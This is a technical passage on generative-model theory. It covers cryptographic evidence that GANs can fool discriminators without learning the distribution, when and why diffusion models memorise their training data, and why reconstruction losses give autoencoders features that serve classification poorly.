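These counterexamples need generators that are larger than the discriminators. But *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives strong evidence, based on an assumption from cryptography, that even a large discriminator would not necessarily force a smaller generator to learn the distribution.

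A pseudorandom generator is a function that stretches a random seed of $m$ bits into a longer string of $d$ bits. No test of polynomial size can distinguish its output from $d$ truly random bits, except with an advantage that shrinks faster than any inverse power of $d$. A pseudorandom generator is local if each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. The function corresponds to the generator in a GAN, and the test corresponds to the discriminator.

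The output of such a function is nevertheless statistically far from random. If $d=2m$, the function can reach at most $2^m$ of the $2^{2m}$ possible strings. For large $m$, a typical random string differs from every reachable string in at least about 11% of its bits. The Wasserstein distance between the output distribution and the uniform distribution is therefore large, even though no practical test can tell them apart.

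Chen and colleagues extend this from bits to continuous data. Their target distribution is the output of a constant-depth neural network $J$ whose inputs are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. In outline, the bad generator takes the signs of its Gaussian inputs as seed bits and stretches them with the local pseudorandom generator. (A network of rectified linear units can compute a sign accurately except very close to zero.) The bad generator then treats groups of the stretched bits as the binary digits of numbers between 0 and 1 and passes these numbers to $J$. If some discriminator could distinguish the samples from the target, we could test any string of bits by applying $J$ and then the discriminator. This test would have polynomial size and break the pseudorandom generator, which contradicts the assumption.

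The conclusion is that a generator of constant depth and polynomial size can stay at least a constant Wasserstein distance from the target while the advantage of every discriminator $f$ of polynomial size, depth and smoothness satisfies

$$\left|\mathbb E\,f(\text{target})-\mathbb E\,f(\text{generated})\right|\le\frac{1}{d^{\,\omega(1)}} .$$

Here $\omega(1)$ is an exponent that grows without limit. The discriminators may be much larger than the generator, and the bound holds for the true distributions, so the result does not depend on limited data or imperfect optimisation. The target only has to be diverse in a technical sense, a condition Chen and colleagues verify for the outputs of certain random networks.

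This failure differs from the mode collapse that the birthday test detects. A generator with a 200-bit seed may have $2^{200}$ distinct outputs, so finding a duplicate would take around $2^{100}$ samples. How much harm the failure does is also debatable. If no polynomial-size network can distinguish the generated samples from real ones, then any practical use of the samples that we can express as such a network, including training a classifier on them and measuring its accuracy, must give nearly the same result as real samples would. The generator has not learned the distribution in the Wasserstein sense, but it has learned a substitute that is equally good for every feasible computation. Arora and colleagues' low-diversity generator is worse in this respect, because a larger discriminator or a person looking for duplicates can expose it.

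Chen and colleagues also tried the construction with a candidate that Oded Goldreich proposed. In the version they used, each output bit is

$$x_a\oplus x_b\oplus x_c\oplus(x_e\wedge x_f),$$

where the five letters mark fixed positions in the seed, $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2, and $\wedge$ gives 1 only if both bits are 1. A discriminator that they trained by standard methods could not distinguish its output from uniform bits. A failed attempt by one training procedure does not prove that no discriminator would succeed, as they acknowledge. The stronger evidence comes from cryptography, where researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms cannot break the candidate.

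### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a well-known assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, so it is worth checking whether the result of Chen and colleagues depends on it. In the $k$-SAT problem, we have $n$ variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions on $k$ variables each, and we have to decide whether some assignment satisfies them all. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm for any fixed $k$ as

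$$(n+M)^{O(1)}\;2^{\,O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

where $M$ is the number of conditions.

The algorithm applies directly to local pseudorandom generators. Suppose we want to know whether any $m$-bit seed produces a given string of $d$ bits. In Goldreich's candidate, each output bit rules out 16 of the 32 possible settings of five seed bits, so this is a 5-SAT problem with $m$ variables and $16d$ conditions. If $d$ is well above $m$, a truly random string almost never has a seed, so an algorithm that solves this problem also breaks the generator. The new algorithm therefore rules out any local pseudorandom generator that is supposed to withstand attacks of length $2^{cm}$.

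Chen and colleagues need a much weaker assumption than that. Their theorem covers discriminators of polynomial size, and the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the refutation does not contradict their assumption. Fortnow notes that subexponential algorithms for all NP problems, meaning those whose solutions are easy to check, would require solving 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, and the new algorithm is not close to that fast. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm is equivalent to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, so it has no practical effect on pseudorandom generators of realistic size.

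A much older kind of attack already takes less than exponential time when the output is long. If we guess $t$ of the $m$ seed bits, the product $x_e\wedge x_f$ becomes linear in about $2t/m$ of the $d$ output bits. Once $2td/m$ exceeds $m$, there are enough linear equations to test each guess by elimination. For $m=10{,}000$ and $d=m^{1.4}$, or about 398,000, this requires guessing about 126 bits. The number of guesses grows roughly as $2^{m^{0.6}/2}$, which is faster than any polynomial but, for large $m$, far below the running time of the new algorithm. Goldreich's candidate therefore never had exponential security at this output length, but the theorem did not require it.

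The assumption remains unproved. If P equalled NP, we could find a seed in polynomial time whenever one exists, and there would be no pseudorandom generators. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in November 2026 (Computational Complexity, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026). Even a proof that they differ would not prove the assumption, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy for typical inputs. Aaronson (*Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, 2026) remarks on his blog that cryptography was conspicuously absent from OpenAI's large release of results in October, and reports hearing that AI companies had begun testing whether their models can break cryptographic methods. A long record of failed attacks by people is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2022.

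Chen and colleagues also show that certain guarantees about fooling discriminators would be very hard to prove, because they would imply major new results in complexity theory. Suppose we could construct an explicit generator that turns $m$ uniform random numbers into at least a constant multiple of $m\log m$ numbers, and prove without assumptions that no smooth discriminator of constant depth and slightly more than linear size can distinguish these from uniform ones. It would follow, for example, that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is the class of problems that small circuits of constant depth with threshold gates can solve, and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ is the class that small circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. This separation is not mentioned in any of the titles of the 40 groups of computer science results from the October release in Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI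 Math Collection*.

### Restricting the generator

All of these counterexamples allow the generator to be a fairly arbitrary network. Bai, Ma and Risteski argued in 2018 that discriminators can do better if we match them to a restricted class of generators. A simple case shows why. Suppose that the real and generated distributions are both Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and that only their means $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ may differ. Let the discriminators be linear functions $w\cdot x$ with $\lVert w\rVert\le1$. Then

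$$\sup_{\lVert w\rVert\le1}\left|\mathbb E_P[w\cdot x]-\mathbb E_Q[w\cdot x]\right|=\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert=W(P,Q) .$$

These very weak discriminators measure the Wasserstein distance exactly. If the generator could produce any distribution, it could fool them all by always outputting the single point $\mu_P$. Restricting the generators to Gaussians excludes this solution.

The same idea works for generators with a computable density. Suppose that the discriminator can compute $f(x)=\log p(x)-\log q(x)$ for any two distributions in the class. The difference in its average output is then

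$$\mathbb E_P f-\mathbb E_Q f=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\ \ge\ 4\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2,$$

where the last step applies Pinsker's inequality twice. If no discriminator achieves a difference above 0.01, the total variation distance is at most 0.05. In certain invertible networks, we can recover the code of any output and calculate how much the network stretches space there, so a discriminator of similar size can compute the density. This does not contradict the result of Chen and colleagues, because the pseudorandom generator in their construction has no inverse that a polynomial-size network could compute.

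The guarantee requires the real distribution to belong to the same class as the generator, or to lie close to it. An invertible network also needs a code with as many dimensions as the data. A typical GAN turns 100 random numbers into an image of 12,288 numbers, so its outputs lie on a thin surface and have no ordinary density. Chen and colleagues note that the bounds in this line of work, including later results, either depend on strong assumptions such as invertibility or become poor in high dimensions.

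Estimating a distribution from samples becomes much harder as the dimension grows. For a general distribution that fills $d$ dimensions, with $d$ above 2, the Wasserstein distance between the distribution and $n$ samples from it shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the distance therefore takes about $2^d$ times as much data, which is a factor of about 1,000 for 10 dimensions and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Statistical convergence rates for GANs improve on this by assuming that the density is smooth, so that nearby points carry information about one another. But these rates usually also assume that the generator and discriminator solve their optimisation problems, which they may not do in real training.

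### Whether training avoids the bad solutions

The counterexamples would matter less if training rarely led to them. Supervised learning gives some hope, since networks that could memorise random labels still generalise well when trained on real ones. A generator would also have to discover something like a cryptographic function to fail as Chen and colleagues describe, and their theorem gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find one when training on photographs.

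Gradient methods provably learn the right distribution in polynomial time for very simple GANs. According to Chen and colleagues, the proofs do not cover many generators used in practice, such as networks of rectified linear units with more than one hidden layer. It is not obvious that a stable end point even exists. Arora and colleagues construct small games in which the two networks cycle forever if each always makes its best response to the other. They also prove that an approximate equilibrium exists when the generator is large, but not that alternating gradient steps would reach one.

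The birthday test is direct evidence that training can result in low diversity, at least for the GANs of 2017. The estimated support stopped growing once the discriminator was wide enough, so something besides the number of weights probably also limited diversity. Arora and Zhang mention the depth of the discriminator as a possible cause.

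## Whether diffusion models learn the distribution or copy the data

We can calculate exactly which function minimises a diffusion model's training loss. A model that used this function would only reproduce its training data. Real diffusion models can generate new images only because training doesn't reach this minimum.

### The denoiser that minimises the loss

Let the training set be $x_1,\dots,x_N$. If we divide Ho and colleagues' mixing formula by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, the noisy version of a randomly chosen training point is $y=x_i+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Let $f$ be a denoiser that estimates $x_i$ from $y$ and $\sigma$, with squared error as its loss.

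Any of the training points could have produced a given $y$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was $x_i$ is

$$w_i(y)=\frac{e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-\lVert y-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

If the denoiser outputs $c$, its expected loss at this $y$ is $\sum_i w_i(y)\lVert x_i-c\rVert^2$. Setting the gradient with respect to $c$ to zero gives the optimal denoiser,

$$f^*(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i(y)\,x_i ,$$

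which is a weighted average of the training points.

Suppose the training set consists of the numbers $-1$ and $1$. The formula then simplifies to $f^*(y)=\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. The table shows its output for $y=0.3$.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Weight on the point 1 | Output $f^*(0.3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

To generate a sample, we start from strong noise and lower $\sigma$ gradually. In a common version that adds no fresh noise, each 10% reduction in $\sigma$ moves $y$ about a tenth of the way towards $f^*(y)$. Because $f^*(y)$ has the same sign as $y$, a positive starting point stays positive and ends at 1, and a negative one ends at $-1$. The model never generates 0, even if the two training points came from a uniform distribution between $-1$ and $1$.

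The same happens with $N$ photographs. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the mechanism as positive feedback. As a sample approaches a training image, the weight of that image grows, which pulls the sample closer. Overparameterised autoencoders can also turn their training examples into attractors, but for them many other solutions have an equally low loss.

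### Why fitting the training data exactly is harmful here

A classifier can fit every training label and still generalise, because its loss constrains it only at the training inputs and its inductive bias determines its output elsewhere. In diffusion training, Gaussian noise can move a training image to any point in the space, so the loss determines the best output everywhere, and only one function minimises it, whatever the network's inductive bias.

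Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, conclude that the theory of harmless overfitting in supervised learning does not carry over to diffusion models. They separate two requirements that are often combined under the term "generalisation": novelty, meaning that samples are not copies of training data, and fidelity, meaning that samples follow the true distribution. For example, a model that outputs pure noise has novelty but no fidelity.

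In practice, a network can copy its training set without coming close to the optimal denoiser everywhere. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, trained one network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on 50,000. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. By this standard, 92.2% of the first network's samples were copies and none of the second's were. (The test would miss a copy of an image that occurs twice in the training set, because the two distances would be equal.)

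Dodson and colleagues then gave the 1,000-image network unseen photographs with noise at a single level. It returned near-copies of training images at most about 26% of the time, and almost never when the noise was very weak. The optimal denoiser for the same 1,000 images returned near-copies nearly 100% of the time when $\sigma$ was below 0.3. Weakly noised training images stay close to the originals, so the network had hardly any training examples near the unseen photographs.

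The network used at medium noise levels determined whether the final samples were copies. When Dodson and colleagues used the 1,000-image network at every noise level, 92.2% of the samples were copies. Replacing it with the 50,000-image network only for $\sigma$ between 0.14 and 8.4 reduced that share to zero. The 50,000-image network alone produced no copies, but replacing it with the 1,000-image network in the same range raised the share to 92.2%. Exchanging the networks at only high or only low noise made almost no difference.

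### An accurate score gives accurate samples

A denoiser determines a score through the formula $(f(y)-y)/\sigma^2$. Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, prove that a model with a sufficiently accurate score generates nearly the right distribution. They require that the true score change by at most $L$ times the distance between inputs at every noise level, that the data have finite variance, and that their KL divergence from a standard Gaussian be finite. If the root mean squared error of the learned score is of order $\varepsilon$, the samples are within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the data distribution after about

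$$\frac{L^2d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With $d=3{,}072$, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 300,000 steps, far more than the 1,000 that Ho and colleagues used.

The theorem allows distributions with many separate clusters, which are usually hard to sample from. It also requires the learned score to be accurate only on average over the noised data, which is what the training loss measures. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension, the true score becomes unbounded as the noise vanishes. Chen, Chewi and colleagues prove a similar guarantee in Wasserstein distance for any bounded data, provided the sampler stops slightly early.

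These results concern the score of the true distribution. If we substitute the exact score of the training set, the same theory describes a sampler that accurately reproduces the training set. The main difficulty is therefore learning the true score, which the guarantee does not cover.

We also cannot easily check whether a network meets the condition. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, bound the divergence between the data distribution $p$ and the model $p_\theta$ by

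$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)\le\int_0^\infty\left[E_\theta(\sigma)-E_{\min}(\sigma)\right]\sigma^{-3}\,d\sigma .$$

Here $E_\theta(\sigma)$ is the network's mean squared denoising error on new images, and $E_{\min}(\sigma)$ is the lowest error that any denoiser could achieve on them. Held-out images give a good estimate of $E_\theta$, but nobody knows $E_{\min}$ for photographs. The bound is also useful only when $E_\theta$ is very close to $E_{\min}$. If the excess error per coordinate is 1% of the noise variance over a tenfold range of noise levels, the bound in 3,072 dimensions allows a divergence of about 71 nats, and Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats.

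### Learning the score can be computationally hard

Song (2024), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, shows that some scores are hard to learn even with plenty of data. His example is Gaussian pancakes, distributions that look like a standard Gaussian in every direction except a secret one, along which the data form thin, evenly spaced layers. A polynomial number of samples is enough to find the secret direction by exhaustive search, and ordinary networks can represent the score. But an efficient algorithm that learned the score accurately could tell the pancakes from a standard Gaussian, which would contradict widely used assumptions in lattice-based cryptography. *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025) derives similar hardness results for mixtures of Gaussians.

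Song points out that a model could pass every efficient test that isn't given the secret direction by generating plain Gaussian noise. The pseudorandom generators for GANs fail undetectably in the same way. The hardness theorems are also worst-case results. Photographs may have a structure that makes their score easier to learn, but the theorems don't identify it.

### Capacity and the size of the training set

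The simplest explanation for novel samples is that the network is too small to store its training set. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports noticeable copying when models are trained on 2,000 or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and suggests that the standard network lacks the capacity to memorise all 50,000.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training pairs of networks on separate sets of CelebA faces and generating images from both with the same starting noise. With up to 100 faces per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the samples resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble the closest training images. At this size, the denoising errors on training and test images also matched at every noise level.

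The choice of 100,000 training faces therefore made little difference to what the networks learned. This is stronger evidence against overfitting than an equal average error would be, but two networks with the same architecture may make the same mistakes.

Limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because much larger networks also generate new images for a long period during training.

### Copying starts later with more data

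Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels. Sample quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces. The networks began to produce copies after about 300 steps per training face. For 1,024 faces this is about 300,000 steps, and for 32,768 it would be nearly 10 million. With fewer than about 330 faces, copying should start before the network reaches its best quality.

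Doubling the network's width halved both of these times. According to Bonnaire and colleagues, the network's limited capacity prevents copying entirely if the dataset exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of weights. With a smaller dataset, the network could copy its data, but training may stop before it does.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportionality between the onset of copying and dataset size in networks with about 500 million weights. They trained these on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. By the end, the share of copies was 1% for the largest training set and reached 100% for smaller ones. When they stopped the 16,384-image run at the onset of copying, the model produced no copies and had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 5.4. They also found the proportionality in a transformer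 that generates text by filling in masked characters.

Favero and colleagues explain the delay with kernel regression, a simplified model of training in which each component of the target function has its own learning speed. The broad shape of the score affects all the data, so the time needed to learn it does not depend on the number $P$ of training images. To make copies, the network must also learn a sharp correction around each training image. Only a fraction $1/P$ of the noisy examples fall near any one image, so learning its correction takes a time of at least order

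$$\frac{P}{\sigma^\nu},$$

where $\nu$ depends on the smoothness of the kernel. Bonnaire and colleagues derive a similar result for networks that train only their last layer.

By the same reasoning, if an image appears 100 times in the dataset, a network should begin to copy it about 100 times sooner. Consistent with this, *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) observes that copied images are typically either repeated in the dataset or far from all the others. A network may therefore copy some images even when the dataset is large.

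A model that has not begun to copy may have learned only part of the distribution. Favero and colleagues show this with strings from an artificial grammar, so they can check exactly whether each output follows the rules. One grammar has three levels of rules and allows 262,144 strings. Learning all its rules takes about 4,096 training strings. A model trained on 16,384 strings broke the rules in fewer than 15% of its outputs before it began to copy. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid outputs only by copying.

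A second grammar has five levels and takes roughly 10,000 training strings to learn. Models trained on 1,024 strings learned the lower levels but never the deepest. Even so, two such models trained on separate strings learned very similar scores until they began copying their training data. Two networks can therefore agree when both have learned the same incomplete version of the distribution. This weakens the evidence from the matching faces generated by Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks, although those faces also looked realistic.

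### Large learning rates

The optimal denoiser is very steep when the noise is weak. In the two-point example with $\sigma=0.1$, its output rises from about $-0.995$ to $0.995$ as $y$ goes from $-0.03$ to $0.03$. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taking a Big Step* that gradient descent with a large learning rate cannot settle on such a function. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent is stable only at minima whose curvature is at most about $2/\eta$, because at sharper ones each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started. A steep denoiser requires a sharp minimum, so when the noise is weak and the learning rate is above a threshold proportional to $\sigma^2$, the network cannot settle arbitrarily close to the optimal denoiser.

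The proof covers one-dimensional data and networks with one hidden layer. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. With a learning rate of 0.05 it generated points close to the training data, and with a learning rate of 2 its samples resembled a Gaussian fitted to those points. Because the data were Gaussian, this test made it easy to generate faithful samples. A model that learned only the mean and covariance of photographs would generate novel but poor images. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee better samples.

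### Architecture and patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli use a model's architecture to predict which new images it will generate. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on a patch of nearby input pixels, and the network applies the same rule at every position. Kamb and Ganguli derive the best denoiser under these two constraints. It has the same form as $f^*$, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how well the patch around it matches patches from anywhere in the training images.

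For example, suppose there are two training images, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, each with two distant pixels. If each output pixel can depend only on its own noisy value $y$, the best denoiser outputs $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$ for each pixel. Sampling then produces $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ equally often. Two of these four images are new, but they may not be realistic. If the pixels are the colours of a person's two eyes, the new images have eyes of different colours, unlike most real faces.

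For larger images, the same process assembles a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally. This accounts for well-known errors such as the wrong number of limbs. After calibrating the patch size at each stage of generation, Kamb and Ganguli could predict the individual images that small convolutional networks would generate. The median $r^2$ between predicted and actual images, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.94 to 0.96 on four datasets for the best-predicted architectures. It was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 for networks with self-attention, which lets distant pixels influence one another. The theory therefore doesn't fully explain how more powerful models keep an image consistent.

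Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe a different bias. Their networks act as if they represented each image by wave-like patterns that follow its contours and shrank the patterns that contained mostly noise. Such patterns are known to be nearly optimal for artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth borders, and the networks denoised these images almost optimally. On artificial images that don't suit these patterns, the networks still used them and performed worse. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this account for convolutional networks but reports that transformers don't appear to share the bias. The delay in copying occurs in both kinds of network, so it probably doesn't depend on this bias.

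### What Marion and Wu found

Marion and Wu argue that early stopping and the linear growth of copying time largely explain why models trained on large datasets rarely copy. In their view, the open question is what a model learns before copying begins. They studied this question on CIFAR-10 with 2,048 to 16,384 training images and networks with 3 to 201 million weights.

More training images delayed copying and improved the best fidelity a model reached before copying began. Larger networks copied sooner but also reached better fidelity, so a single ratio of capacity to data cannot describe both effects. Smaller batches and larger learning rates improved fidelity too. These gains appeared during training, whereas Wu and colleagues' theorem describes the end point of training.

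Marion and Wu's result on when copying begins conflicts with earlier work. In their runs, copying began after a number of steps inversely proportional to the batch size, as would be expected if it depended on how often the network had seen each image. Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying still began later on larger datasets when every step used the whole training set, and concluded that repetition was not the cause. Favero and colleagues also found that batch size hardly changed when copying began. The experiments differ in their optimisers and ranges of batch size, and it is unclear which difference matters.

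The usual way to detect overfitting also failed. Marion and Wu measured the distance from the generated images to both the training and the test images, using FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages Wasserstein distances over one-dimensional projections. The two distances stayed almost equal throughout training, even when the model was producing copies. The triangle inequality explains why. For generated images $Q$, training images $A$ and test images $B$, any distance $\mathcal D$ that satisfies it gives

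$$|\mathcal D(Q,A)-\mathcal D(Q,B)|\le \mathcal D(A,B),$$

and the right-hand side is small because both sets come from the same distribution. With the full Wasserstein distance, $\mathcal D(A,B)$ would be large in high dimensions, but projections hide most of that difference. The denoising loss on test images does reveal the onset of copying, but it is a poor guide to how good the samples look.

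Marion and Wu also found an unexpected double descent. In a run with 2,048 images and about 92 million weights, the distance from the generated images to the real ones fell, rose and then fell again. For part of training, the model had a low loss but generated a distribution far from the true one. Overfitting can't explain this, because the distances to the training and test images changed together. Marion and Wu checked whether the network was learning different noise levels at different times but found no meaningful pattern. They did not see the double descent in similar experiments on ImageNet, so it may not affect larger models.

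### Memorisation without copies

A diffusion model can denoise its training images better than new ones even when it does not produce copies. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, compared denoising errors on training and validation images for strong models, including ones trained on ImageNet. The validation error was higher, especially at medium noise levels, and the relative gap grew with training time and model size. After enough training, the validation error began to rise while the training error kept falling.

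Kaiser and Kollmann also examined the clean images that the models predicted at intermediate stages of generation. As training progressed, the similarity of these predictions to training images rose relative to their similarity to validation images, which did not decrease. Some memorisation therefore occurs before the models begin to copy. Marion and Wu's conclusion seems well supported for exact copies but not for subtler effects of the training data.

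Kaiser and Kollmann reproduced the gap between training and validation error in a toy model that smooths the optimal denoiser. They blurred the training set with Gaussian noise of width $\delta$ and used the optimal denoiser for the blurred set. A larger $\delta$ reduced the gap. But such a denoiser only generates training points with added noise, which for photographs would be grainy copies. To generate good new images, a network has to smooth mainly in the directions in which real images vary.

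### Learning data on a low-dimensional surface

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, show how denoising can reveal those directions. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface of $k$ dimensions inside a space of $d$ dimensions, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. For weak noise of variance $h$, the score at a point $x$ near the surface is approximately

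$$-\frac{x-\Pi(x)}{h}+\text{a bounded correction},$$

where $\Pi(x)$ is the closest point on the surface. The first term pulls $x$ back to the surface. The correction depends on the surface's curvature and on how the data are distributed along it. With $h=0.0001$, a typical displacement away from the surface in one direction is 0.01, and the pull is then $0.01/0.0001=100$. The correction stays bounded as $h$ shrinks, so the loss at weak noise mainly rewards learning where the surface is.

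Huang and colleagues analyse a procedure that separates these tasks. A first network learns to project noisy points onto the surface. A second model, with fixed features and a trainable last layer, then learns the correction. Under their assumptions, the rate at which the second model's error falls with more data depends on $k$ instead of $d$, so the amount of data needed does not grow exponentially with $d$, as it usually would. However, the theorem for the first stage assumes unlimited data, an infinitely wide network and a special training schedule with slowly vanishing noise, and the second stage uses fresh data. The analysis therefore does not show that ordinary training of a single network finds the surface before it begins to copy the data.

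Marion and Wu cite related results showing that the surface is easier to learn than the density on it. If this also holds for photographs, a model's new images could all look real even though some kinds appear far too often and others too rarely.

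## Why good reconstruction can miss what a classifier needs

A network that reconstructs new images accurately may still produce codes that a simple classifier cannot use to predict the label. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, attribute this to the squared-error loss. If a linear autoencoder leaves a direction of the data out of its code, the loss rises by the variance along that direction, whether or not the direction helps to predict the label. A change in lighting alters nearly every pixel, so it has a higher variance than a change in the shape of a beak, which alters only a few. Balestriero and LeCun argue that the details that separate classes often lie in low-variance directions, which the network learns late or never.

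### A code that keeps the wrong variation

Suppose each image consists of two independent numbers. The first, $x_1$, is the background brightness, with mean zero and variance 100. The second, $x_2$, is 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs, which are equally common. The table compares two linear codes, each a single number.

| Code | Reconstruction | Mean squared error | Variance kept | Best possible accuracy |
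|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $(x_1,0)$ | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| $x_2$ | $(0,x_2)$ | 100 | 1% | 100% |

A linear autoencoder keeps the brightness $x_1$, which is the first principal component. Brightness is independent of the label, so no classifier that sees only $x_1$ can do better than chance. More data would not change which component the autoencoder keeps.

A code of two numbers would keep both $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the autoencoder would learn them at very different speeds. In a linear autoencoder with small initial weights, the weights for a direction grow at a rate proportional to the variance along it, so gradient descent needs about 100 times as many steps to learn $x_2$ as to learn $x_1$. By the time it has learned $x_1$, the loss has fallen by 99%, and someone watching the loss might well stop training then.

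### Where the class information lies in photographs

Balestriero and LeCun tested the idea by removing some of the principal directions from every image in a dataset and then training a classifier on what was left. On TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, a small convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 45% when trained on the top directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when trained on the bottom directions, which account for 20%. (The two sets overlap, so the variance percentages add up to more than 100.) The bottom directions also gave higher accuracy on other datasets, except those whose images have no background.

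"Uninformative" is too strong a word for the top directions, since a classifier using them still beats the 0.5% accuracy of guessing among 200 classes. The comparison also favours the bottom set, which contains far more directions because a few top directions account for most of the variance in photographs. The experiment shows that a small code would omit a lot of class information, but a single low-variance direction may still be less informative than a single high-variance one.

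A second measurement takes the size of the code into account. Let $t_j$ be the $j$-th principal component of an image, scaled to variance 1, and let $y_c$ be 1 for images of class $c$ and 0 for others. In the form that appears in Balestriero and LeCun's proof, the alignment between reconstruction and classification is

$$A(k)=\frac{\sum_{j\le k}\sum_c\left(\mathbb E[t_j\,y_c]\right)^2}{\sum_{j}\sum_c\left(\mathbb E[t_j\,y_c]\right)^2},$$

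the share of the linearly predictable label information that the first $k$ components contain. In the cat and dog example, $A(1)=0$ and $A(2)=1$. For images without backgrounds, alignment was already high when $k$ was 20% of the input dimension. It was lower for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For TinyImagenet it grew only in proportion to $k$, so full alignment required a code as large as the image.

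Balestriero and LeCun also tracked the errors of deep autoencoders along each principal direction during training. Both convolutional and fully connected networks learned the top directions first and the bottom ones much later. The theory only partly covers this result, because the linear analysis extends to a flexible nonlinear encoder throughout training if the decoder is linear, but only at the start of training if the decoder is nonlinear.

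Another experiment compared pairs of autoencoders trained on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. One network in each pair minimised only the reconstruction error, while the other also received labels through a classifier attached to its code. Networks with the same reconstruction error, on both training and test images, had classification accuracies ranging from 50% to almost 90%. The difference persisted with a nonlinear classifier on the codes. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct well and have a code useful for classification, but the reconstruction loss does not favour such a code, and in this experiment finding one required labels.

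### Why added noise does not help and masking can

A denoising autoencoder has to undo some damage, which might lead it to choose different directions. Suppose the data have variance $v$ along a direction and the added noise has variance $a$. Including this direction in a linear code reduces the loss by

$$\frac{v^2}{v+a}.$$

If $a$ is the same in every direction, this gain still increases with $v$. With $a=10$, the gain is 90.9 for the brightness and 0.09 for the label, so the autoencoder still encodes the brightness. Balestriero and LeCun prove that Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions does not change the best linear predictor built on a linear autoencoder's code, whatever the task or the noise level. The proof does not cover nonlinear networks or noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

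Masking changes the objective in another way, because a hidden pixel cannot contribute to its own reconstruction. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, study a linear autoencoder whose code is a single number, the component of the image along a unit vector $r$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the pixels and $\rho$ the probability of hiding each one. The part of the loss that rewards a choice of $r$ is proportional to

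$$r^\top\Sigma\,r\ \text{ without masking},\qquad \rho(1-\rho)\,r^\top(\Sigma-\operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\,r\ \text{ with masking}.$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains each pixel's own variance, and masking removes it. Only the covariances between different pixels remain.

For example, suppose an image has three pixels. The first is noise with variance 100, and the other two both equal the label, 1 or $-1$. Without masking, the reward is 100 for a code that copies the first pixel and 2 for one that combines the other two. If we hide each pixel half the time, the rewards become 0 and 0.25, so the autoencoder keeps the label instead of the noise.

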